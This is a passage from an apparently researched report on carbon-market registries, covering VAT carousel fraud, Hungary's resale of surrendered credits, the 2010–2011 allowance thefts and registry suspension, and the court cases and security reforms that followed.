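After three reminders and a consultation, the administrator could disconnect a country that still had not paid its fee. In 2009 it disconnected one registry over an unpaid fee for 2008. The registry was apparently Russia's, since the UNFCCC's tables show that it was suspended in 2009 and that Russia's $121,455 was the only 2008 fee still outstanding. Russia had a large surplus of units, so the administrator cut off a major potential seller over a fairly small bill.

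The fees did not depend on how much work each registry created. Staff at the service desk spent much of their time on failed transactions and mismatched records, most of which came from the same few registries. In 2012 a participant at the administrators' annual meeting asked that registries pay for incidents caused by their own faults or their users' errors. The UNFCCC invited governments to consider whether such charges would be practical.

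## Tax fraud and resold credits that passed the checks

Outages and faulty messages held up transactions that should have gone through. From 2008 to 2010, the registries also completed transfers that criminals used to defraud European tax offices, and in 2010 Hungary sold project credits that companies had already used once. In both cases the units were genuine and the sellers held them, so the transfers passed the logs' checks.

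### How the tax fraud worked

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses charge their customers and pass on to the state. A business can reclaim the VAT it pays on purchases for its own work. *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (Sartor, 2011) explains that a company paid no VAT on EU allowances it bought from another EU country, but did pay it on allowances bought within its own country.

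With VAT at 20 per cent, the fraud went like this:

1. A trader buys allowances from a foreign seller for €100, free of VAT.
2. The trader sells them to a company in its own country for €100 plus €20 VAT.
3. The trader owes the €20 to the tax office but disappears with it.
4. The company that bought the allowances reclaims the €20 it paid.

The tax office has received nothing and has paid out €20. The buyer may be entirely honest.

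The trader could even sell the allowances for less than it paid. If it buys them for €100 and sells them for €95 plus €19 VAT, it takes in €114, and the customer gets a bargain. If the customer then sells the allowances abroad, free of VAT, the same gang can buy them and start again, which is why investigators call this "carousel fraud".

Criminals had already committed the same fraud with mobile phones and computer chips, but Europol, the EU's police agency, thought the carbon market was easier for them. Its spokesman Rafael Rondelez, in remarks that Green Left's *Europe* (2010) reprinted, pointed out that traders in ordinary goods had to prove that the goods had crossed a border. Allowances crossed borders by registry transfer, usually within minutes. This speed was convenient for power companies, but it also let gangs repeat the fraud quickly.

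### Five billion euros

Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) put the loss to national treasuries at about €5 billion over 18 months. It estimated that fraud accounted for up to 90 per cent of trading in some countries. Several trading platforms noticed an unusual rise in volume in late 2008. Trading peaked in May 2009, when several hundred million allowances were traded in countries such as France and Denmark, at about €12.50 each.

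Europol gave no calculation for the €5 billion, but a rough check suggests it is plausible. VAT at 20 per cent on a €12.50 allowance is €2.50, so the fraudsters would have had to sell about 2 billion allowances without handing over the tax to governments. That is close to the total that Europol said governments had allocated to factories and power stations, but the same allowance could be sold many times. Those sales would have been worth €25 billion, less than a fifth of 18 months' trading in a market that Europol valued at €90 billion a year. Nobody seems to have counted the losses case by case. Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, tried to establish the total for the EU and could not.

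The best evidence of the fraud's scale is the drop in trading after governments changed their tax rules. France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain did so in 2009, and Europol reported that trading in those countries then fell by up to 90 per cent. Honest companies had little reason to trade less, since they could reclaim the VAT anyway. Some of the lost trade probably came from honest companies that had unknowingly bought from the gangs and resold, so the fall includes all trading that depended on the fraud, not just the criminals' own. Some of the fraud may also have moved to other countries.

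Denmark's parliament passed its own law on 3 December 2009. The Irish Times' *VAT fraud in carbon trading may cost over €5bn* called it an emergency measure on the eve of the Copenhagen climate summit, but the law did not take effect until 9 April 2010.

In March 2010 the EU changed its VAT directive to let any member state introduce a "reverse charge", which makes the buyer responsible for the tax. In the example above, the company would pay the trader only €100, then declare €20 of VAT to the tax office and deduct the same €20. The trader would never hold the tax money. But the directive did not require governments to introduce the reverse charge, and in July 2015 EUobserver reported that the EU's auditors still considered the carbon market at risk of VAT fraud.

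The police were slower to act than the tax authorities. Europol (2010) reported that officers raided several hundred offices across Europe and arrested more than 100 people in 2010. Italian authorities raided about 150 companies in eight regions on 17 December alone, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits*.

### False names in the Danish registry

The EU system let private individuals and companies with no emissions to cover hold accounts, and each country's registry administrator was supposed to check who they were. These checks mattered because a trader who planned to disappear would prefer not to open an account in his own name.

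Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, found in 2012 that for four and a half years people could trade through the Danish registry under false identities. EU rules called for proof of identity, but the two Danish agencies responsible had not asked for it. The Danish Energy Agency learned of the problem in July 2009 and tightened the requirements for new accounts. It did not start collecting documents from existing account holders until December, so anyone already trading under a false name could continue for about five more months.

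On 1 December 2009 the newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* called Denmark a haven for carbon fraudsters. The Danish Energy Agency's *Collaboration among authorities makes carbon trading fraud more difficult* rejected the charge. The agency said that its registry followed the EU rules on opening accounts and that there was no evidence of extensive VAT fraud through it. It also said that Danish tax officials could see registry data that few foreign tax officials had.

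The audit contradicts the claim about the rules. The claim about the lack of evidence also looks weak, because days later Europol named Denmark as one of the places where suspicious trading had peaked. Danish tax officials may well have had better access to the data, but that would have helped little if the name on the account was false.

The logs could not make up for the missing identity checks. They tested whether a transfer was valid, and a transfer from an account in a false name looked the same as any other. They could not check the tax either. Denmark's business ministry explained in an answer to parliament (Erhvervs- og Vækstministeriet, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 216 alm. del*, 2013) that the registry recorded only the movement of allowances between accounts. The price, payment and VAT were matters for the buyer and seller.

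The central records did contain some clues. The EU log stored every transfer, so an analyst with permission to search it could have looked for accounts that repeatedly bought from abroad and sold at home within hours. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 920/2010* (2010) gave tax authorities, police forces and Europol a right to request transaction data for investigations. They could also get anonymised data to search for suspicious patterns.

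The same regulation set out what a person had to provide to open a trading account:

- proof of a bank account in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway)
- evidence of identity, such as a certified copy of a passport
- evidence of a permanent or registered address.

Administrators could refuse applicants under investigation for fraud, and they had to give every other registry the names of those they refused. If they had not shared the names, a gang refused in one country could have applied in another.

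The new rules still depended on national administrators to apply them. Member states had to introduce the minimum security standards as soon as the Commission published the regulation in October 2010. Sartor reports that by 24 January 2011 only half of the 27 had done so, and that the Commission had limited power to make the others comply.

By 2013 Denmark had gone further than the common rules. It required foreign companies to register for Danish VAT before they could hold an account, and at least one person with access to each account had to live in Denmark. The business ministry reported that no foreign company had a trading account in the Danish part of the registry at the time. These rules made false foreign companies less of a problem, but they may also have put off honest ones.

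### Why Hungary could sell used credits

The Hungarian case depended on the difference between surrendering a unit and retiring it. A factory in the EU system surrendered units to its government to cover its emissions, using EU allowances or, up to a limit, project credits. The government separately had to retire units to meet its Kyoto target. Both obligations covered the same tonnes, but the Kyoto rules did not require the government to retire the particular units its factories had surrendered.

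Suppose a Hungarian factory emitted 1,000 tonnes and surrendered 1,000 credits, called certified emission reductions, from a project in China. Hungary then had to retire 1,000 Kyoto units to cover those tonnes. It could retire 1,000 assigned amount units from its own surplus and sell the Chinese credits. The Kyoto accounts still balanced, because Hungary had retired one unit for every tonne and no country had yet counted the credits towards its target.

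Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) says that Hungary's government retired surplus assigned amount units in place of some of its real credits and then resold those credits. A UNFCCC table of Hungary's holdings at the end of 2010 is consistent with this account, showing 49.6 million assigned amount units and no certified emission reductions in the retirement account.

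The government had a good commercial reason. According to *Japanese firms eye Hungarys CO credits* (2010), it had a surplus of 140 million assigned amount units, which some environmentalists dismissed as "hot air". Project credits sold for more than these units, and Climate Action Network says governments faced fewer restrictions on how they spent the proceeds.

Like the doubtful joint implementation projects in Ukraine and Russia, the swap turned spare units into credits that were easier to sell, so a foreign buyer could emit more without Hungary having to emit less.

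József Molnár, the environment ministry's chief of staff, told Bloomberg that Hungary had sold 1.7 million used credits for €9 to €9.50 each, which comes to about €16 million (*CO2 Market Rift Over Hungary May Shrink Trading, Investors Say*, 2010). Other reports put the number between 800,000 and 2 million. Molnár said the ministry had hardly paid attention to this market until Deutsche Bank raised the idea. The bank confirmed it had considered a deal but said the proposal had failed its due diligence.

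### From Budapest to a Paris exchange

The EU scheme did not allow anyone to surrender the same credit twice. Hungary said it had made this clear and had sold the credits only for use outside Europe. In Japan, where companies' emissions targets were voluntary, an environment ministry official told ENN that using the credits would not be a problem.

The ministry sold the credits to a Hungarian broker, Hungarian Energy Power, which sold them to Microdyne, a small trading company in London. Microdyne sold them to a client in Hong Kong that it would not name. Hungarian Energy Power told Bloomberg that its sale had excluded use in the EU scheme, and Microdyne said it had warned its client that companies had already surrendered the credits.

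A later seller left out the warning. Molnár said that 7,000 of the credits had traded on BlueNext, a carbon exchange in Paris. According to Chestney (2010), in *EU blocks re-use of offsets BluexNext to resume*, the ministry and the exchange agreed not to name the company that had sold them without the warning. Ordinary credits were trading at €11.76 on 22 March, so a seller could gain more than €2 on each used credit by passing it off as unused.

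The restriction on the credits existed only in sales contracts and letters between traders. In the registries, the credits were still valid Kyoto units. EU rules prohibited surrendering a credit twice, but, as Sartor explains, a loophole let companies in the EU scheme receive used credits in their accounts. A company could therefore pay full price for a credit and discover that it was useless only when trying to surrender it.

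BlueNext suspended immediate-delivery trading in these credits on Wednesday 17 March and resumed it the following Monday. The 7,000 used credits were only about 0.4 per cent of the number Hungary had sold. But buyers on an exchange do not normally choose individual credits, so anyone who bought there risked receiving used ones.

The effect on prices was modest. Certified emission reductions cost €1.45 less than EU allowances on 11 March and €1.62 less on 22 March. Henry Derwent, head of the International Emissions Trading Association, a trade group, told Bloomberg that the wider gap reflected traders' view that the credits had become riskier. He also thought the affair would make it harder to persuade the United States, Japan and Australia to follow Europe into emissions trading.

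According to Isra-Mart's *Hungary to restart carbon sales after recycling fray* (2011), the controversy over the used credits froze the Hungarian government's whole programme of carbon sales in 2010. Hungary planned to restart the programme in the second half of 2011 and expected to raise €22–30 million, more than it had made from the used credits.

### Closing the loophole

On 18 March 2010 the European Commission suspended the process by which companies counted project credits against their emissions, except for about two weeks before the annual deadline of 30 April. This limited the supply of used credits that governments could resell. But Derwent pointed out that companies would still surrender credits during those two weeks, and some of those credits might return to the market.

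The permanent fix came in the October 2010 regulation, which barred anyone from surrendering a used credit a second time or transferring it to a company's or trader's account in the EU scheme. A government could move it only to a retirement account, from which it could not be sold. The regulation also required a public list of the serial numbers of all surrendered units, updated every 24 hours, so that buyers could check whether a credit had already been used. The Commission had originally promised to end the reuse of credits by August.

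A transaction log could deal with this problem. The registries already recorded which credits companies had surrendered and what type of account each transfer was going to, so the Commission only had to add a rule. A log could not have stopped the VAT fraud this way, because the relevant information was in tax returns.

### Who was supposed to check

| Question | Who was responsible | Could the logs have checked? |
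|---|---|---|
| Did the seller pass on the VAT? | National tax offices | No, the transfer did not include the price or tax |
| Was the account holder using a real name? | National registry administrators | No, the identity documents were not part of the transfer |
| Had a company already surrendered the credit in the EU scheme? | The European Commission and national governments | Yes, but until October 2010 no rule stopped used credits from returning to companies' accounts |

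Officials mainly pointed out that the Hungarian sale was legal. Jos Delbeke, who ran the Commission's climate department, acknowledged in a statement quoted by Isra-Mart (2010) that the sale was "possible" under Kyoto rules, although he was concerned about double counting. He told Bloomberg that the Commission had advised Hungary against selling. An adviser to the Lithuanian government, which had not ruled out similar sales, objected to "demonizing legal carbon trade".

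They were right about the law, but each side had relied on someone else to keep the credits out of Europe. Hungary relied on a string of private traders, at least one of whom could make money by staying silent. The Commission relied on governments not to sell valuable credits that they were allowed to sell. Derwent's explanation that the Commission had drafted its rules badly is more convincing than blaming Hungary alone. Two sets of rules applied to the same credit, and the Commission had not dealt with credits that were used up under one set but still valid under the other.

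Sartor defended emissions trading itself, arguing that VAT fraud in mobile phones does not lead anyone to conclude that there should be no market for phones. He added that the carbon frauds had not increased the number of EU allowances, so the limit on emissions still held. This is a fair defence of the climate policy, but it is less reassuring about the registries, because taxpayers lost about €5 billion through a system whose own accounts were in order.

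Recording prices and tax details in the registries would have done little by itself to stop the fraud. A trader who planned to disappear could have entered the correct price and VAT, and the log's checks could not have shown that he would never pay the tax. The tax office would have found out only when the payment was due, and by then he could have sold the allowances and closed his office.

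## Stolen allowances and the suspension of every EU registry, 2010–2011

The tax fraudsters of 2008 to 2010 generally bought the EU allowances they traded. From January 2010, other criminals stole allowances from the accounts of companies and a government and quickly resold them. A year later, the European Commission stopped most transactions in all 30 European registries.

### From deceptive emails to attacks on registries

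On 28 January 2010, account holders in several European registries received fake emails asking them to enter their account details on a website. Seven of the German registry's nearly 2,000 users gave away their access data, according to *Phishing attack on emissions trading accounts* (2010), a press release from Umweltbundesamt, Germany's federal environment agency.

One victim was Armstrong, a German maker of floor coverings. An employee replied to an email that seemed to come from the German registry. *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on the court case that followed, reports that within hours the thief had moved 1,000 of the company's allowances to an account in Denmark and 21,000 to one in Britain.

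The next theft was more than 70 times larger. On 16 November 2010, someone moved 1.6 million allowances out of the Romanian account of Holcim, a cement company, sending one million to Italy and 600,000 to Liechtenstein. These figures come from *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016* (2016), in which the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on Holcim's claim for compensation.

On 10 January 2011 attackers broke into the Austrian registry, and 488,141 allowances went missing from a government account. Eight days later thieves took 475,000 allowances, worth about €7 million, from the Czech registry. The first company to report the theft was Blackstone Global Ventures, a Czech manager of environmental assets. Forest Trends' *Carbon Crooks Arrested in Romania?* (2011) reported that the theft happened only days before a security upgrade that would have prevented it. On 27 January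 the power company CEZ (2011) announced that it had lost another 700,000 allowances in the same attack.

### Half a million or two million?

Early reports gave very different totals for January 2011. Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011) suggested about half a million allowances, which is close to the Czech figure of 475,000 alone. A day later, European Commission's *Emissions Trading* (2011) gave a best estimate of roughly 2 million and warned that some registries had not yet confirmed their losses. The amounts that individual victims reported account for most of the larger figure:

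| Account holder | Allowances missing |
|---|---|
| Blackstone Global Ventures, Czech registry | 475,000 |
| CEZ, Czech registry | 700,000 |
| Austrian government | 488,141 |
| Total | 1,663,141 |

This leaves a gap of about 337,000. Greek losses probably explain some of it, since Groendahl and Krukowska (2011), in *Austria Says It Has Got Back 237,100 Frozen CO2 Certificates From Sweden*, named Greece, Austria and the Czech Republic as the countries that lost allowances. In April they still put the total at a little over 2 million. That total excludes Holcim's 1.6 million, because the thefts they counted all happened in 2011.

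The euro values depend on the price at the time. At €14 each, 2 million allowances were worth €28 million, the figure in EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits*. By April the price had risen, and they were worth about €34 million.

Sources also disagree about which countries' registries the thieves attacked. Agence Europe added Poland and Estonia to the three that lost allowances, while Sartor added Romania and Italy. The Commission counted only three attacks between the start of the year and 21 January. The most likely explanation is that some lists included registries that stolen allowances had only passed through, or that had closed as a precaution.

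### The route of the Czech allowances

The environmental news site Mongabay, citing the market analysts Point Carbon, reported that the 475,000 Czech allowances went to an account in Poland, then to Estonia and then to Liechtenstein, where the trail ended. The batch was evidently split up along the way. On 3 February an Estonian official told AFP (2011) that stolen Czech allowances were still in the Estonian registry, in the name of people who were not Estonian. Registries told ICIS Heren, an energy news service, that some of the allowances taken from Blackstone and CEZ were frozen in Britain, Germany and Estonia.

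Each of these transfers had to pass both the UN log and the EU log. If the reported route is right, the Czech allowances crossed three borders, and each log approved all three transfers.

The logs accepted the transfers because the stolen allowances were as valid as any others. EU officials blamed a mixture of hacking and stolen passwords, but with either method the registry sent the logs an ordinary, correctly formatted proposal. Reconciliation would not have detected the thefts, because the registry had recorded them as normal transfers and its records matched those in the logs.

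A transaction log could show that a registry had proposed a transfer, but the system relied on the registry to confirm that the account's owner had ordered it. A central system for AI training runs would rely on national registries in the same way if an intruder could use a stolen password to file or alter a developer's report. It would hold no units for a thief to sell, but the reports themselves might be worth stealing.

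Fast transfers between countries helped the thieves, as they had helped the VAT fraudsters. EurActiv reported that the stolen allowances were on sale within minutes. Holcim did not formally notify the Commission until eight days after its loss. By the time a victim complained, the allowances could be in a country where the victim's police had no authority. CEZ expected the allowances to be easy to track because they had serial numbers and could go only to another registry, but someone in each country still had to look for them.

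### Austria disconnects, then everyone stops

*Austrian emissions registry shut due to hacking* (Chestney, 2011) reports that Austria closed its registry and disconnected it from both logs. Disconnection kept the thieves from moving anything else out of Austria, but it also shut out every honest Austrian account holder. It did nothing about the allowances that had already left, and it didn't protect other registries with weak security. The Czech, Greek, Estonian and Polish registries closed too.

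At 7 p.m. on 19 January, the day after the Czech theft, the Commission stopped account holders in all 30 registries from transferring allowances or Kyoto units. The suspension covered sales within a country as well as between countries. The registry regulation allowed the Commission to suspend access if a security breach threatened the whole system.

The Commission acted in a day, without hearing the registries first, and suspended even the registries of countries that had done nothing wrong. The Compliance Committee, by contrast, had taken months to suspend Greece in 2008. The Commission's approach was defensible as a temporary safety measure, since a stolen allowance could reach a well-run registry within minutes, but it would have been much harder to defend as a punishment.

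During the suspension, the Commission still let governments hand out the year's allowances and let companies report their emissions and surrender allowances to cover them. Governments had to issue the new allowances by 28 February, and companies had to surrender enough for the previous year by 30 April, so a long, complete shutdown would have made it impossible to obey the law.

Companies could also keep trading futures, which are contracts for later delivery. The Commission said the suspension affected only trades for immediate delivery, which made up less than a fifth of the market in 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Breach Closes European Emissions Trading Systems*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that several large exchanges and a clearing house had stopped trading emissions contracts. Sartor says futures trading continued, so the exchanges had probably stopped only contracts for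 immediate delivery.

Trevor Sikorski, an analyst at Barclays Capital, told EurActiv that the closure could cost carbon traders around €70 million a week, two and a half times the value of everything stolen in January. His figure was a prediction, and nobody knows how much more the thieves would have stolen if the registries had stayed open. The Commission and Sartor both found that prices hardly moved.

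### Reopening one registry at a time

The Commission had originally suspended transfers for one week. Member states' representatives unanimously backed its handling of the problem on 21 January, and by the following Monday they had agreed on minimum security requirements for reopening. According to IISD's *Transactions on EU Emission Trading System Suspended* (2011), each country had to supply an independent report confirming that its registry met the requirements.

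The requirements were confidential. In its *Update On Transitional Measure* (2011), the European Commission said only that they resembled those for online banking. Secrecy made it harder for attackers to prepare, but it left companies unable to judge whether their registry was safe. The Commission reviewed each report and announced each reopening 24 hours in advance.

| Date in 2011 | Registries resuming normal operations |
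|---|---|
| 4 February | France, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia, the United Kingdom |
| 11 February | Portugal |
| 16 February | Spain |

Sartor, writing that month, counted Estonia, Belgium and Luxembourg as cleared to reopen as well, which made ten.

Germany had escaped the January attacks. According to Umweltbundesamt's *The German Emissions Trading Registry* (2011), since November 2010 its registry had confirmed important actions with a code sent to the user's mobile phone, and the Commission's review found no fault with it. German companies still lost the use of their accounts for more than two weeks because other countries had been careless.

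EurActiv reported that some governments that had fallen behind on the EU's security standards said they could not afford them. One official answered that spending tens of thousands of euros could prevent losses of millions, and Jos Delbeke, head of the Commission's climate department, called himself "a bit speechless" at the negligence. The official's argument holds for Europe as a whole, but an individual finance ministry might see it differently, because it would pay for the upgrade while the losses fell mainly on companies, some of them abroad.

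Reopening the registries one at a time gave the slower governments a reason to hurry, because their companies could not trade on the spot market while competitors elsewhere could. The Commission had lacked this leverage before the suspension.

The suspension also delayed the return of stolen allowances. Liechtenstein had frozen some of Austria's missing allowances and was willing to give them back, but ICIS Heren's *Liechtenstein to return stolen EUAs to Austria* (2011) reported that it could not do so until both registries had reopened.

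### Serial numbers that few people could use

Every allowance had its own number and none could leave the registry network, so stolen ones should have been easy to recover. Sartor pointed out that officials could, in theory, identify them quickly, trace them and block their sale.

Austria came closest to this. Reuters reported on 7 February that the missing allowances were frozen in accounts in Liechtenstein and Sweden. In April, Groendahl and Krukowska reported that 237,100 allowances had been returned from Sweden under a court order. Subtracting these from the number missing suggests that about 251,000 had been in Liechtenstein.

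Other victims and potential buyers had less information. The Commission said in February that the law did not allow it to publish the serial numbers of stolen allowances, that the affected registries had not given it complete information, and that it had no power to investigate the thefts itself. The EU log recorded transfers, but the Commission did not necessarily have a full list of which ones were thefts. According to ICIS Heren, traders had to rely on whatever the national registries chose to put on their websites.

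A public list of stolen allowances would have let buyers check an allowance before paying for it. It could also have harmed innocent owners, because anyone who regretted a sale could have falsely reported the allowances as stolen, and their value might have collapsed before a court examined the claim.

### Holcim against the Commission

A victim of theft could demand little, as Holcim found. On 24 November 2010 it asked the Commission to freeze its stolen allowances and the accounts they had passed through. The Commission replied on 14 December that recovery was a matter for national law and national police, that it had no power to block the allowances, and that transaction data were confidential for five years. Holcim had also wanted all transfers stopped until the registries had standard banking security. The Commission called this "disproportionate" and said there was no legal basis for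 it.

Five weeks later the Commission did almost exactly that.

Information moved slowly even through official channels. Romanian prosecutors asked for the transaction data through the Belgian courts on 11 January 2011. On 7 April the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, sent them a CD-ROM and a hard drive with 300 gigabytes of information. The Commission refused Holcim's own request for the data the same day.

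According to Aggregates Business' *Court ruling confidentiality and European emissions trading*, Holcim recovered the 600,000 allowances that had gone to Liechtenstein but not the million that had gone to Italy. The million apparently passed through registries in Britain, France and elsewhere before being sold on exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam. *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit* reports that companies including International Power and ScottishPower surrendered some of them to cover their emissions and said they had bought them in good faith. Once those allowances had been surrendered, the only practical remedy was money.

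In July 2012 Holcim sued for compensation, claiming that the Commission should have disclosed where the allowances were and blocked them. The EU's General Court dismissed the claim in 2014, and the Court of Justice dismissed Holcim's appeal on 7 April 2016 and ordered it to pay the costs.

The CJEU held that registry data were generally confidential and that any exceptions had to be narrow. The police and other public bodies with access to the data could pass them to the victim, who could use them to sue. Holcim objected that this left its rights at the discretion of prosecutors. The judges answered that the prosecutors had received the data, though this had taken nearly five months from the theft.

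Holcim also pointed out that the Kyoto rules required national registries to publish information about units and transactions. The argument was reasonable, since EU allowances were also Kyoto units at the time. But the court treated the two as different in nature, because governments used Kyoto units to meet treaty obligations while companies traded allowances as commercial assets. It therefore did not apply the Kyoto publication requirements to allowances.

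Holcim argued that the Commission had the technical means to block particular allowances and had shown in January 2011 that it could stop everything. The judges found that the Commission had no legal power to block allowances after a theft like this one. EU law barred governments from registering a transaction if the log's automated check had found an irregularity, but the Commission's emergency power covered only access to a whole registry, and only when the entire system was at risk.

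The Commission could therefore halt the whole European spot market but could not hold back one company's stolen allowances. This is a strange division of powers, though the judges were probably right that the regulation divided them this way. They were less persuasive about the timing. Forest Trends' *European Commission Halts Emissions Trading After Registry Breach* (2011) quotes the Commission's notice of 19 January, which justified the suspension by "recurring security breaches in national registries over the last two months". Holcim had lost its allowances almost exactly two months earlier, so the theft that had not justified a suspension in December was part of the case for one in January.

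Holcim separately sued Romania's environment agency. A Romanian court rejected that claim too, and Carbon Pulse's *LafargeHolcim to appeal Romanian court’s dismissal of stolen EUA lawsuit* reported that the company would appeal.

### Who owned a stolen allowance

Armstrong had more success against the company that had bought its allowances. Zen Holdings had offered 21,000 of them to Winnington, a British trading company, which paid €267,645 and resold them almost immediately for a profit of €4,855, or about 23 cents each. Winnington had no part in the email fraud. In *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012), the High Court had to decide which of the two companies should bear the loss.

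The judge, Stephen Morris, first had to decide whether an allowance was property. According to InforMEA's summary, he used a test from an earlier case about waste management licences. The law must give the holder an exemption from a fine, the holder must be able to transfer that exemption under the law, and the exemption must have value. An allowance met all three conditions, so English law could protect it as intangible property.

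He then ruled that the thief had gained "some form of de facto legal title" by taking control of Armstrong's account, but that the thief held the allowances on trust for Armstrong. Winnington had received trust property and would have to pay for it if the company had known enough to make keeping the benefit unconscionable.

Winnington had asked Zen for documents to establish who its customer was, and Zen sent only some of them. When the allowances arrived, Winnington asked Zen to confirm that they had come from Zen's own account. Zen did not reply, and Winnington paid anyway. Morris concluded that Winnington had either shut its eyes to the obvious or recklessly failed to make the enquiries that an honest and reasonable person would have made.

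Winnington said that its checks were meant to prevent money laundering and VAT fraud, not to establish who owned the allowances. But the account number alone should have been a warning. The High Court explained that each number showed the account's country and whether it belonged to a trader or to an operator of a factory or power station. InforMEA describes Zen as a Dubai company, but the allowances had come from a German manufacturer. Armstrong argued that anyone with the number could look up the holder's name on the EU log's public website. If so, Winnington could have discovered the theft with a free search.

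Morris ordered Winnington to pay Armstrong money because the allowances were long gone. He added that Armstrong would have won even if it had never lost legal title, because a buyer with this much warning could not claim to have bought in good faith.

Clifford Chance criticised Morris's reasoning, which did not discuss the traditional English rule that nobody can pass on a better title than they have. Under that rule, a thief should have no title to pass. The firm also thought that German law, which apparently gave buyers strong protection, might have governed what happened in a German account, although neither side had argued this. Lawyers quoted in an article posted by OPCOM, Romania's power market operator, thought that a court there could still order an allowance's return if the recipient had acted with malicious intent, depending on the judge.

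A company that bought a stolen allowance in 2011 might therefore have to return it or pay for it, or might be able to keep it, depending on the country and on what it had asked the seller. EU rules adopted that year gave a buyer acting in good faith full title to an allowance, even if the seller's title was defective. Clifford Chance expected this right to apply once a single EU registry opened in the summer of 2012. National courts would still decide what counted as good faith, so a buyer that asked as few questions as Winnington might also lose under the new rule.

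## Reforms after the thefts

The thieves of January 2011 needed only one badly protected registry, because an allowance stolen there was valid everywhere. The EU responded by tightening security and putting all its allowances in one registry. The UN log also connected registries outside Europe, where its administrator could only suggest improvements to governments.

### One registry run by the Commission

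Twenty-nine European registries moved onto a shared computer system on 19 June 2012. Within that system, the European Commission ran a single database of EU allowances, called the Union registry. National administrators continued to deal with account holders.

| Task | Before June 2012 | After June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the database and software | National administrators | Commission |
| Protecting logins and transfers | National administrators | Commission |
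| Opening accounts and checking identities | National administrators | National administrators |
| Supervising account holders | National administrators | National administrators |
| Meeting the Kyoto target | National governments | National governments |

Each country still needed its own registry for Kyoto units, so the log had to treat the shared system as 29 separate registries. According to the UNFCCC, the log's administrator tested the new software in December 2011 and April 2012, then recertified all 29 registries in June. The tests covered "distinctness", presumably whether the log could still distinguish one country's registry from another's. The Commission had planned to open the system in January 2012 but postponed the opening by about five months.

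Some transactions were slow during the switch. In June the log's nightly comparisons found mismatches only in European registries, and nearly all of these occurred during the switch. The UN and EU service desks then had to review which desk was responsible for which incidents.

### What the EU had already decided

The EU had decided to centralise its registries before the thefts. A law of April 2009, nine months before the first deceptive emails, required allowances issued from 2012 onwards to be held in a single registry. The EU was about to replace separate national limits on companies' emissions with one limit for the whole scheme, so there was less reason to keep national databases. The log's administrator assessed the technical impact of the single registry in 2010.

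| Reform | Decided |
|---|---|
| Single registry for EU allowances | April 2009 |
| Common identity checks and minimum security standards | October 2010 |
| Independent security reports before registries could reopen | January 2011 |
| Delayed transfers, lists of trusted accounts and protection of good-faith buyers | November 2011 |

The EU had therefore chosen two of the main remedies before the worst month of thefts, but one was not yet running and many governments had not carried out the other. The thefts mainly led the EU to add safeguards to a registry it already planned to build.

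### Safeguards for account holders

Since 2007, EU rules had required registries to encrypt their connections with account holders. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a password on its way to the registry, but it doesn't protect a user who types the password into a fake website.

The Union registry required a second login factor, such as a code sent to the user's mobile phone. The access data that seven German users gave away in 2010 would have been much less useful to a thief who also needed their phones. But a thief can use a convincing fake website to collect the code too and enter it before it expires, so users also had to confirm transfers separately.

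The rules also provided for a second authorised person to approve transfers. A thief then has to deceive two people, rather than one as in the Armstrong theft, unless the company lets one of them use both logins.

Fast transfers had helped every kind of thief, so the new rules made many transfers wait 26 hours before they became final. During the wait, an account holder who suspected fraud could ask the national administrator to cancel the transfer. This would have given Armstrong a chance to stop a theft that took only hours, but the wait helps only owners who notice in time, and Holcim had taken eight days to notify the Commission.

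Lists of trusted accounts helped less attentive owners. A company could restrict transfers from its account to accounts on its list, and adding a new one took seven days. A thief who had taken over the company's account would have had to add his own account to the list and go unnoticed for a week before he could send allowances to it.

The rules exempted some transfers between trusted trading partners from the delay, because waiting more than a day harms honest traders. Delays also made it harder for VAT fraudsters to circulate the same allowances repeatedly. But a gang that controlled several accounts could list them as each other's trusted partners, so identity checks remained the better defence against that fraud.

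All these measures depended on the registry's own software being secure. In Austria the attackers had broken into the registry, and an intruder who can alter the database directly does not need anyone's password or phone.

Protecting good-faith buyers made trading on an exchange safer, but a theft victim like Holcim would find it even harder to recover allowances from the companies that had bought them.

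### Ninety-five controls

The UN system had no single registry to fall back on. In 2012 a working group of registry administrators and developers listed what it had learned from the first Kyoto period, and the UNFCCC passed on two suggestions about security to governments:

- They could require outside auditors to check every registry against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.
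- They could ask the log's administrator to disconnect registries that were malfunctioning or under attack.

The administrator could already disconnect a country that had not paid its fee. There was also an emergency procedure for security breaches, but the second suggestion implies that registry managers wanted a clearer instruction to respond to an attack by disconnecting.

The administrator then set up a security working group with the people who ran the registries. The group's findings appeared in the UNFCCC's *Options for, and road map to, information security implementation* (2014). The existing UN standards mostly protected the connection between a registry and the log. They did not cover the physical security of equipment, who was responsible for security, or how to manage a security incident. A registry could therefore meet every requirement for a secure connection and still send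 the log a transfer made by a thief.

The group listed 95 technical, administrative and physical security controls and rated the cost of each. A high rating meant buying and running a system that did not yet exist, a medium one meant adding features to an existing system, and a low one meant little or no new spending.

| Type of control | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
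| Already mandatory under UN standards | 8 | 10 | 9 | 27 |
| Treated as obligatory by ISO/IEC 27001 | 21 | 25 | 4 | 50 |
| Recommended in addition | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 35 | 43 | 17 | 95 |

The group gave no total cost in euros, which made it hard for a finance ministry to judge the proposal. But nine of the 17 controls rated as expensive were already mandatory. Of the 68 controls that would have been new requirements, only eight were rated as expensive.

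The 17 registries that answered a first, voluntary survey had put the mandatory controls in place but only some of the others. Thirteen of them were part of the shared European system, so the answers about software covered far fewer than 17 separate systems.

The group offered governments two options:

1. "Business as usual" would leave each country to decide on security beyond the existing standards. It would cost nothing extra, but the group advised against it, warning that security incidents could go unrecognised because there was no structure for reporting them.
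2. "Further implementation" would begin with a risk assessment of each registry. The group would then choose the most useful controls, national registries would install them and report on progress, and an outside security expert would help.

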